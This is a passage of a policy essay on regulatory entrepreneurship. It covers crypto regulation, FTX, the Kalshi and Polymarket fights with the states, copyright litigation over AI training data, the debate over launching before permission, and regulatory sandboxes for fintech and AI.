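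Barry and Pollman expected national law to be difficult to change because a firm gets only one fight over it. The cryptocurrency industry got several, because it could split its demands into separate bills and win the easier one. It also got much of what it wanted from the SEC without a statute, by supporting a president who would appoint different people. Most startups can't take that route, which cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars. The changes at the SEC also last only until another president reverses them.

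### FTX's customers

Customers bore much of the risk while the law was unsettled. Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and later ran it from the Bahamas. By early 2022, investors valued it at $32 billion. He secretly let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX was about $8 billion short and filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

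FTX and Bankman-Fried had also lobbied for a 2022 Senate bill that, like the Clarity Act, would have given the CFTC authority over much of the crypto market. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried put more than $100 million of customers' money into campaign contributions before that year's elections.

Stealing customers' deposits was already illegal, so clearer securities law wouldn't have stopped Bankman-Fried from doing it. Rules on how exchanges hold customers' money might have made the theft harder. Japan required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, and FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their assets again in February 2023. LedgerX, an American subsidiary of FTX supervised by the CFTC, also kept customers' money separate and stayed solvent.

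Most other customers waited more than two years. The bankruptcy plan promised nearly all of them at least 118% of their losses, measured in dollars at November 2022 prices. Someone with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim of about $16,900 and would receive about $20,000, but a bitcoin cost about $95,000 when repayments began in February 2025.

Both sides in the Clarity Act debate can cite this case. The industry says unclear American rules pushed customers towards exchanges abroad, while the industry's opponents say a company that wanted to protect its customers could have followed the existing rules for brokers. The Japanese customers' experience supports a narrower point, that keeping customers' money separate from the company's matters more than which agency is in charge.

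### Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction markets are repeating the strategy with help from federal law. On Kalshi, a customer can buy a contract that pays a dollar if a team wins a game and nothing if it loses. Buying the contract for 60 cents is much like betting 60 cents to win 40. Kalshi registered with the CFTC as an exchange in 2020. A registered exchange can usually list a new contract the day after filing it with the agency, unless the agency objects. In January 2025, Kalshi began offering sports contracts nationwide, including in states that ban sports betting.

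Kalshi argues that these contracts are swaps, a type of financial contract that can depend on whether an event happens. Federal law gives the CFTC exclusive authority over swaps on registered exchanges, so Kalshi says state gambling law doesn't apply. The states reply that this reading would make almost any sports bet a swap, and that Congress is unlikely to have overridden their gambling laws in a financial reform without saying so. If Kalshi's argument succeeds, it could operate nationwide without asking each state legislature for permission, as DraftKings and FanDuel had to.

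Three federal appeals courts have now ruled in disputes over whether state gambling laws apply to Kalshi. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi in April 2026, according to Grigera Naón's *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June* (2026). In August, another court sided with Nevada, holding that trading Kalshi's sports contracts is gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026). The Sixth Circuit then held that Tennessee and Ohio could apply their gambling laws to Kalshi, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws* (2026).

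Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, began without registering with the CFTC. In January 2022 it paid the agency a $1.4 million penalty and agreed to keep Americans out, then grew abroad using cryptocurrency. In July 2025 it paid $112 million for a small exchange that already had a CFTC licence, and that December it reopened to Americans. Investors had valued Polymarket at $8 billion in October 2025, more than 5,000 times the penalty.

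Founders also face the threat of prison again, this time from a state. In late October 2026, Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counts three petitions waiting at the Supreme Court and expects the justices to take up the dispute, perhaps this term. If they side with Kalshi, even Utah, which bans all gambling, will have to allow Kalshi's sports contracts. Kalshi already has millions of customers, and if the states win, it will have to get gambling licences or leave, state by state.

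## AI developers and copyrighted training data

AI developers need federal judges to accept their reading of copyright law, much as Kalshi needs them to accept its reading of a financial statute. To build language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, companies copied millions of books, articles and web pages, almost always without asking. They relied on fair use, as Napster had for music. No court had decided whether fair use covered this copying when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time two judges ruled on the question in June 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using these chatbots.

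### How training copies a book

To train a language model, software removes a word from a passage, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model's internal numbers according to whether the prediction was right. After billions or trillions of repetitions, those numbers reflect how people put words together.

Training a language model on a book requires copying the text. Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened to their books. Engineers made a working copy of each book they selected, then a second copy without page numbers and other clutter. They converted the second copy into tokens, short runs of characters represented by numbers, and copied the tokens repeatedly during training. The plaintiffs argued that the finished model was a further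 copy because it had memorized their books almost word for word. Alsup assumed they were right, since it didn't change his decision.

Much of the training text came from the open web. Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages and gives them away, supplied about two-thirds of the data for Meta's first two Llama models, according to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). But developers especially wanted books, which are long, coherent and usually well written. In early 2021 one of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, and a year later the company downloaded at least two million more from another pirate library. Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022.

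### Why almost nobody asked

AI developers trained on copyrighted work partly out of habit. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, traces the practice to university researchers, who found that larger and more varied datasets made better models. Companies adopted the method for commercial products, which have a weaker claim to fair use than academic research.

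Seeking permission was also slow. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But authors, rather than publishers, usually held the right to license a book for AI training, and no organization could grant it for all of them. Some publishers didn't reply, and only one proposed a price. Meta gave up in 2023, after the question had reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. By then, staff had confirmed that LibGen already contained most of the books on offer from certain publishers, which suggests that the difficulty of licensing wasn't the only reason Meta gave up.

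Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". The company became less keen on pirated books for legal reasons, and in 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source. He e-mailed major publishers about licences, but let the conversations lapse and instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

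Anthropic might have struggled to pay for five million books in 2021. At an assumed $10 each, they would have cost $50 million, and the company had just raised $124 million. Three years later it could easily afford them. Copying the books first let a young company put off a large expense until it could raise money on much better terms, much as Uber's early growth made its later fundraising easier.

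### Bartz v. Anthropic

American judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; how much of the work the defendant copied; and the use's effect on the work's market. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

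On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled that training Claude was fair use, because Anthropic used novels to build a tool that writes new text, not to read them as buyers do. He compared this to a person who reads the classics and learns to write from them. He accepted the copying of whole books because training needed an enormous amount of text and Anthropic filtered Claude's answers so that the public saw none of the copies. The authors who sued didn't claim that any of Claude's answers had infringed their copyright, and Alsup wrote that this would be a different case if any had.

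He didn't extend this to the pirated library. Anthropic had planned to keep the books "forever", including those it had decided never to use for training. He therefore treated building the library as a separate use, in which each pirated copy replaced a sale. He found that scanning the purchased books was fair because each file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic already owned.

### Kadrey v. Meta and harm to the market

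Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. But he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases. He disagreed with Alsup about the fourth factor, which he considered the most important.

Chhabria considered three kinds of harm. One was that a model might reproduce the books, but neither side's experts could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of them. Another was that the authors might lose licence fees, but both judges refused to count that loss. Anyone who copies without a licence deprives the owner of a fee for that use, so if the lost fee counted, the owner would always win.

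The third kind is market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can help people produce huge numbers of new ones. None of them copies a particular book, but together they take readers away from human authors. Alsup had considered this no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria called that analogy "inapt" because one person with a model can generate countless books quickly. But the plaintiffs in his case had barely raised the argument and had no evidence that Llama had hurt their sales, so he had to rule for Meta.

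| Factor | Anthropic's training | Anthropic's pirated library | Meta's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| Nature of the work | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Amount copied | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| Effect on the market | Fair | Unfair | Fair, for lack of evidence |
| Overall | Fair | Unfair | Fair |

Chhabria's view of the economics seems more realistic, since schools don't produce writers at that rate. Dilution will still be hard to prove because, as he recognized, the right comparison is with a model trained without copyrighted books. If that model could flood the market almost as well, the copying caused little of the harm. The theory was still unsettled more than a year later, according to Law360's *IP Notebook*.

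The judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria thought he had to judge Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training, so using LibGen did not by itself defeat Meta's defence. He left open a claim that Meta's file-sharing software had passed pieces of the books to others during the downloads.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup planned a trial over Anthropic's pirated library, and in July 2025 he allowed the authors to represent other copyright owners whose books were in it. He called the downloading "Napster-like" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification*. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. Anthropic based its estimate of its exposure on five million works, which would come to $750 billion at that rate. Alsup rejected its argument that the potential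 damages were a reason to refuse a class action, according to the law firm McKool Smith. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* reported that he also refused to pause the case while Anthropic sought an appeal.

Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Many of the seven million files were duplicates, and many books didn't qualify because their copyright wasn't registered in time, which left about 482,000 works. The settlement came to roughly $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees, about four times the legal minimum of $750 and 2% of the maximum.

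In the same month as the settlement, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement equaled about 12% of the new money and 0.8% of the company's value, but about 30% of its annual revenue, which was then running at about $5 billion. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but it could keep the models.

### The ROSS decision

ROSS Intelligence, a legal search startup, couldn't pay to end its copyright dispute with Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's summaries. ROSS used the memos to train a search engine, which it advertised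 as a competitor to Westlaw.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected ROSS's fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that ROSS had used the summaries for "a highly similar purpose" and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw. She noted that ROSS's software wasn't generative, because it could only return passages that judges had already written. ROSS had closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Veoh, YouTube's former rival, also went out of business before winning its appeal.

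Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties in the generative AI cases to test the Third Circuit's reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026) sides with copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

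Mills goes further than Madigan's title and reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. That reading would contradict both California judges. The court's summary of its holding is narrower and depends on ROSS's similar purpose and direct competition with Westlaw. Even read narrowly, the decision could hurt a developer whose chatbot answers questions about the news, since its users may stop reading the newspapers that supplied the answers. A novelist would find it harder to show direct competition.

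### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times made roughly that argument when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In 2025 a judicial panel combined its case with others by authors and publishers in federal court in Manhattan. According to Luckett (2026), many plaintiffs objected because they wanted a judge to hear their arguments individually. ChatGPT had grown to 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and the combined cases were still pending in November 2026.

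On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department supported OpenAI, telling the court that training on publishers' work is fair use (Constantin 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). The department argued that rules which hold back American AI companies threaten national security, and that only the largest companies could afford to train models if they had to pay for licenses. A spokesman for the Times replied that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies.

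The Department is right that large companies can bear these costs more easily, as ROSS and Anthropic show. But political support helps AI developers less than it helped cryptocurrency firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission could drop its own case against Coinbase, but the government can't drop a newspaper's lawsuit, and the judge doesn't have to accept the government's opinion.

Congress has not settled the question either. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025, Lee (2025) advised waiting for the courts. Copyright owners are still suing, and filed eight new AI cases in November 2026 alone, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

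### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no general fair-use doctrine, but a 2019 directive allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which means analysing them by computer. Copyright owners can opt out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The EU's AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Constantin points out that this requirement applies to any model they sell in the EU, even one trained elsewhere. An opt-out is of limited use to an author whose book is already in a pirate library, because the person who copied it won't have kept the notice.

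Courts disagree about whether a trained model contains copies. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost exactly, so the court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of them and that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover those copies. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled against Getty Images, a photo agency, in its main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI. The judge held that the company's image generator was not an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

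The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich court had evidence of near-exact lyrics, while the London court found that the model before it stored no images. In April 2025 a Hungarian court sent the EU's highest court its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether training a chatbot counts as reproduction and whether the mining exception covers it.

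The British government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's. Only 3% of respondents to its consultation supported it, while 88% wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case, according to an article in The Bookseller quoted by Currier. People who depend on copyright had the strongest reason to respond, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but they do show how few users of AI products came forward to defend them.

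### Whether a court could undo the training

American courts can order a defendant to destroy infringing copies, and the Times has asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles. There is a precedent in consumer law, where in 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial-recognition software it had developed with customers' pictures. In a copyright case, much would depend on whether the model counts as a copy. Knowing Machines' *Can GenAI companies train their systems on images, text, code* suggests the argument that it does is weaker if the model retains the works only in a very abstract form.

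Removing one book is harder than deleting the whole model. Training on each passage slightly changes many of the model's internal numbers, and later passages change the same numbers again, so no separate part can be cut out. The reliable method is to train the model again without the book, which can cost tens of millions of dollars or more for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the text. In 2023 two Microsoft researchers did this with a Llama model and the Harry Potter books, but others later recovered some of the supposedly removed content. A filter can stop a chatbot from reciting a book without changing the underlying model.

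Meta also let the public download its Llama models. Even if a court ordered Meta to delete one, everyone who had already downloaded it could keep a working copy.

Developers replace their models often. Anthropic released seven more versions of Claude within little more than two years of the first. A court could therefore leave existing models alone and require the company to train the next one on books it had bought or licensed. The company would have to do most of that training anyway. Anthropic began buying printed books before any court told it to.

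### Licences and the price of copying first

Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He wrote that if developers need copyrighted works as badly as they say, they will find a way to pay for them. A defendant that loses on fair use often just has to buy a licence, and must stop copying only if it can't or won't pay.

Developers have since bought many licences. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, a reported $250 million or more over five years. Later that year HarperCollins offered its authors a deal with an AI developer, reportedly Microsoft, that paid $5,000 per book for three years, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, the 482,000 works in the Anthropic settlement would have cost about $2.4 billion. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, so copying the books may have cost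 it less than licensing them. However, it might have negotiated a lower price for so many books, and the settlement covers only its past conduct.

These deals weaken the claim that licensing books and newspapers is impractical, though to license the open web a developer would still have to find and pay the owners of billions of pages. Developers take a legal risk by signing these deals, because if other courts adopt Mills's reading of the ROSS decision, each new licence will be evidence of the market that defeats fair use.

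## Launching first or asking first: the dispute over legitimacy, and regulatory sandboxes

AI developers copied books before any court had decided whether that was legal, and Anthropic may have paid less than if it had asked for permission. Uber, Airbnb and Binance also launched first and argued about the law later. Defenders of this approach think it brings useful products to the public sooner and exposes bad laws. Critics think a company shouldn't choose which laws apply to it.

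### Who has to prove what

The fullest case for launching first comes from Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), published by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Permissionless innovation means allowing new products by default and dealing with problems as they appear. Anyone who wanted to stop a product in advance would have to make a compelling case that it would cause serious harm.

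Precautionary regulation requires a firm to show that its product is acceptably safe before launch, as drug companies must. Thierer attacks a stricter version, in which inventors must prove that a product will cause no harm at all. Few regulators require that. Drug agencies, for example, routinely approve medicines with known side effects. But waiting also has risks, and a regulator that considers only the risks of approval may never approve anything. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* notes that critics call this a "paralysing effect".

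Thierer's main argument is about what people lose when regulators delay new products. If a regulator lets a harmful product through, people can see the victims, but if it blocks a useful one, nobody knows what they missed. His example is the early internet. In 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that it was illegal to use the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, for anything that didn't directly support government business. Online commerce took off only after the government lifted such restrictions around 1990. People clearly lost a lot by waiting, but this is a poor example of precaution, because the government was limiting the use of a network it paid for and hadn't asked anyone to prove that online shopping was safe.

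The Covid pandemic provides a better example. According to the Mercatus Center, some people, including distillers who made hand sanitizer, ignored rules to relieve shortages, and officials later suspended some of those rules. But most new products don't meet an urgent need, and the harm from delaying them is much harder to judge.

In a later book, Thierer (2020) defends "evasive entrepreneurs", innovators who don't always follow legal or social norms. He thinks legislatures and courts no longer restrain the American government properly, and that people who get round a bad rule can force officials to reconsider it. He also expects many crackdowns to fail, because tighter rules can increase evasion and firms can move somewhere with looser rules. That prediction has a mixed record, since San Francisco got rid of unlicensed scooters in about ten weeks and New York's short-term listings collapsed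 once Airbnb had to check registrations.

*Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a blog post, concedes that supporters of launching first and supporters of asking first both lack a widely shared definition of harm. Some people would count a taxi driver's lost income as a harm and others would call it ordinary competition, so they would disagree about what Uber had to prove even if they agreed on the facts.

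### What people learn from using a product

Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) makes a democratic argument for launching first. San Francisco told Uber to stop before many residents had tried ordering a car by phone. If Uber had obeyed, officials would have settled the matter while most voters knew nothing about it. Kang thinks a firm that carries on creates a "quasi-referendum", in which people try the service and then tell their representatives what they think. The public can also reject the service, as he believes it did with scooters and with Airbnb in New York.

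Edelman and Geradin (2016), in *Spontaneous Deregulation*, describe an older case. A British law of 1865 limited mechanical vehicles to two miles an hour in towns and four elsewhere, and required someone to carry a red flag at least 60 yards ahead. A few motorists broke the law, risking fines of up to £10, or more than $1,100 in 2015 money. Support for the rules faded as more people saw the benefits of cars, which would have been hard to see at walking pace, and Parliament loosened the rules in 1896.

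But a launch doesn't always produce good evidence. Investors subsidized Uber's early fares, so riders didn't learn from those trips whether they would accept the later price. Tesla's Autopilot has been on American roads since 2015, yet the federal crash reports can't show how safe it is. The public learns much more if someone has to collect the results and publish them.

Kang's referendum also has no rules about who votes or whether the result counts. Austin held a real referendum in 2016, and Kang treats Uber and Lyft's defeat there as evidence that their success depended on public support. He mentions only in a footnote that the state later overruled the city. He does accept that popularity doesn't protect a firm from a competitor or injured customer who can sue.

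### Laws that protect small groups

Some laws survive because the people they hurt never organize. Suppose a licensing rule costs a million passengers $5 a year each and earns 1,000 licence holders an extra $4,000 each. The rule does more harm than good, because passengers lose $5 million and licence holders gain only $4 million. But only the licence holders have enough at stake individually to attend a council meeting about it.

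Barry and Pollman think regulatory entrepreneurs can defeat such laws by organizing the people who lose from them. In the 75 years before they wrote, the number of taxi medallions in New York City rose from about 12,000 to about 13,000, while Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years. Miami-Dade County once had rules with no obvious benefit to passengers. According to Kang, passengers had to order any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay more than three times the taxi rate.

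The same problem affects many other jobs. Fewer than 5% of American workers needed a licence in 1950, compared with more than 30% by the time Barry and Pollman wrote. In Utah, one woman who wanted to braid hair for money faced nearly two years of school and $16,000 in tuition. No company was likely to fight the requirement for her, because firms fight bad laws only when those laws keep them out of a large market, and there isn't much money in organizing hair braiders.

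They also tend to ask only for the reform they need. New Jersey's 2015 law on direct car sales covered only makers of zero-emission vehicles that had a state licence before 2014, which in effect meant Tesla. Elio Motors, which was planning a $6,800 petrol car, did not benefit. A successful firm can therefore become the next small, organized group with a law in its favour.

Barry and Pollman also describe cases where popular support is weak evidence that a change is good. Voters may let a local factory pollute a river if the dirty water flows to other towns. They may also misjudge their own interests, which is one reason for laws against gambling.

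### People who never agreed, and rivals who obeyed

Edelman and Geradin worry more about people who had no choice about a risk than about customers who choose to get into an unlicensed car. If neither Airbnb nor the host pays for the fire-safety equipment that a hotel would need, the guest gets a cheaper room, but the neighbours share the risk of fire and save nothing. Wheelchair users can also lose out, because American taxi fleets usually have to guarantee accessible cars and Uber and Lyft did not. In a field experiment by Edelman and two colleagues, Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests whose names suggested they were black. Hotels are legally required to treat guests equally, but it was unclear how far that requirement applied to Airbnb's hosts.

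*Efficiencies and Regulatory Shortcuts* (2016) looks for rules that would keep what these platforms do well while protecting customers and preventing harm to everyone else. This approach is more useful than a general position for or against asking permission. Under it, the case for launching first is fairly strong for an online accounting service, whose users can judge the results, and weak for a self-driving car, which can injure pedestrians.

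Competitors who followed the law have a separate complaint. The price of a New York taxi medallion fell from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 by 2016, according to Kang. Much of the original price came from a shortage that passengers were paying for, so the drop was partly a gain for the public. But a driver who borrowed to buy a medallion in 2013 was obeying the city's rules, and the medallion then lost most of its value because the city didn't enforce them. Edelman and Geradin report that taxi businesses filed more than a dozen lawsuits against Uber in American courts and that judges dismissed almost all of them on procedural grounds.

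Launching first can also weaken democratic control, even when voters like the product. A council that considers a new service before launch can choose among many rules. If it waits until thousands of people earn their living from the service, any strict rule will visibly hurt someone, and the company will have set the timing and terms of the debate.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

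A regulatory entrepreneur tries to reach that later stage as quickly as possible. Thierer agrees that once people take a new product for granted, it is extremely hard to take away, and he welcomes this as a check on regulators. The two sides therefore largely agree that a popular launch is hard to undo, but disagree about whether the company or the regulator is more likely to be wrong.

Collingridge advised favoring technologies that remain easy to correct. A city can collect scooters in an afternoon and Tesla can switch off Autopilot with a software update, but Meta can't recall a Llama model that thousands of people have downloaded. On this view, a company should have to prove more before releasing such a model than before putting out scooters, even if the scooters are more likely to hurt someone in the first week.

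### The comparison with civil disobedience

Thierer calls some of this behaviour "technological civil disobedience". The comparison appeals because some famous lawbreakers were right about the laws they broke. In 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. wrote that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". The philosopher John Rawls later defined civil disobedience similarly, as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law meant to change the law or government policy.

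Most of the companies fail this test. Uber hid its cars from inspectors and paid its drivers' fines so that the penalties wouldn't stop them. Binance helped large American customers disguise where they were. DraftKings and FanDuel did operate openly, but they fought the penalty in court and acted for commercial reasons. Thierer avoids the problem by defining civil disobedience very broadly, to include refusing to obey laws that a business finds expensive "or perhaps just annoying and irrelevant". Under that definition, using a device to evade a road toll would count as civil disobedience.

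Kang, who is sympathetic to these firms, borrows from two scholars of property law, Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal, who argue that squatters and protesters can improve the law by breaking it. But Peñalver and Katyal regard lawbreaking as a tool of people without property or power, and Uber had billions of dollars and a team of lobbyists. Kang also doesn't claim that the firms act with the moral depth of the civil rights protesters. He therefore relies on the information that lawbreaking produces, which can be useful whatever the lawbreaker's motives are.

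Other writers disagree about whether a company could ever engage in civil disobedience. Ripken (2024), in *Corporate Civil Disobedience*, argues that companies can break laws conscientiously and that their dissent can help democratic debate. A 2025 article also titled *Corporate civil disobedience* is more skeptical, partly because many large companies are run internally like authoritarian governments. The political writer Charles Murray urged companies to disobey rules that were "pointless, stupid or tyrannical". The Center for Progressive Reform's *Corporate Crime Is Not ‘Civil Disobedience’* replied that he had misunderstood the concept.

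In *Corporate Disobedience*, Pollman (2018) weighs several factors rather than applying a single test: whether the company broke the law openly, whether it was seeking to change the law or only reacting to enforcement, and whether it was run for profit. American company law already forbids knowing lawbreaking, but it mostly leaves enforcement to shareholders, who may be profiting from the violation. Openness seems the most important of her factors. When a firm breaks a rule openly, officials can respond and a court can decide who is right. Secrecy prevents both, and it also undermines Kang's argument, because voters can't judge conduct they don't know about.

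### Old laws and new technology

Legislators could also respond to new products by passing fewer new laws. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules about fraud, contracts and injury usually adapt well enough to new technology, including AI. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. He objects that legislators have to guess where the technology is going, that large companies help write the rules, and that agencies find the rules hard to update. He wants legal change to be rare, modest and general.

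This is an argument against many special AI laws, but it doesn't excuse a firm that breaks the general ones. Long-standing copyright law was enough to close Napster, and a jury applied ordinary injury law to Tesla. But general laws mostly work after the damage is done, as FTX's customers found, and a defendant with no money left can't compensate anyone.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, sees a much deeper problem with autonomous AI. He believes that autonomous AI, unlike a company that launches in a grey area and hopes for approval later, is moving beyond the distinction between legal and illegal. Software has no legal personality, its decisions may not be traceable to anyone's intention, and it doesn't fear punishment. He calls this condition "a-legality" and expects even authoritarian governments to lose control of it.

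Veitch concludes too quickly that the law can't reach software because software isn't a legal person. A dog isn't a legal person either, and courts hold its owner responsible when it bites someone. He is more convincing about practical obstacles. He cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that large technology companies can move across borders easily while the agencies pursuing them are small, poorly funded and confined to one territory. Governments will also find it harder to withdraw from AI the more deeply they build it into their work. These are serious enforcement problems, but a court could still decide who broke the law.

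### The British sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under supervision with some rules relaxed for a limited time. It is meant to provide evidence from real use before too many people depend on the product. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known sandbox for financial companies in 2016.

A firm had to show that its product was genuinely new, was meant for the British market and would probably benefit consumers. It also had to explain why it needed the sandbox and be ready to start testing. The FCA then agreed the terms of a trial, which usually lasted up to six months. It could limit the number of customers and require the firm to warn them about the risks or set money aside for compensation.

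Most firms without a licence received a restricted one that covered only the test. The FCA could also waive or modify its own rules, explain how a rule applied to the product, or promise not to take enforcement action if the firm kept to the agreed terms. It couldn't waive an act of Parliament. Each firm needed an exit plan to protect customers if the product failed. A case officer followed the trial, and the firm reported its results at the end. A successful firm could then ask the FCA to lift the restrictions.

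In its first year, the sandbox received 146 applications. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to test.

The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and that at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. Those figures don't show what would have happened without the sandbox. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues made a proper comparison in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements. They found that after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital and were about 50% more likely to raise any. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive.

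Some of this may come from selection, since the FCA was trying to choose good firms. Investors may also have treated admission as a seal of approval, in which case the sandbox partly moved money to admitted firms from similar firms outside it. A firm's survival is also weak evidence that its customers are well served, since a lender that charges too much can survive for a long time.

Letting regulators choose which firms enter a sandbox is a problem in itself. Officials have to decide which products are "genuinely new", and even professional investors often get this wrong. The chosen firm gets advice, easier rules and better access to money, while a competitor with a similar product pays the full cost of compliance. Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell call this "the sandbox paradox" in their 2020 article of that name. A regulator may also be reluctant to close a firm that it picked and publicly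 praised. Offering the same relief to every firm that meets published conditions would reduce the favouritism, but the regulator would have to supervise many more trials.

### Sandboxes for AI

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. This year's amendment to the Act moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Small companies get priority and generally pay nothing. The Act's requirements still apply in a sandbox, so it mainly provides supervised advice. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, but it still has to compensate anyone it injures.

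Utah goes further by relaxing state rules for individual companies. A 2024 law created an office that negotiates agreements with AI developers, and each agreement has its own limits and safeguards. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covers about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software can renew prescriptions in that class on its own.

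Prescription renewals are a sensible place to test automation because a human doctor has already prescribed the drug. The important result will be how often the software renews a prescription that a careful doctor would have stopped. Such mistakes may be rare, so 250 renewals may not reveal them. If the software made a dangerous error once in 500 renewals on average, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 250.

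Texas has had an AI sandbox since January 2026. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence it would otherwise need, and must report every quarter on the system's performance, risks and user feedback. The state's attorney general can't punish the company for breaking a rule that the program has waived. But the program can't waive the state's bans on certain harmful uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage self-harm, and neither Texas nor Utah can waive federal law.

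Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply to the White House's science office for relief from federal regulations, two years at a time and for up to ten years in total. That is a long time for a test, and longer than the nine years Uber took to go from its first app to the stock market.

### Whether a fast firm would apply

A sandbox restricts growth, which is what a regulatory entrepreneur most needs. The hypothetical service described earlier, whose users double every month, becomes too big to ban in less than seven months if it launches without permission. If it first spends six months in a sandbox that limits it to its original 1,000 users, it needs more than a year, and when the sandbox period ends the regulator has all the evidence it needs to refuse permission.

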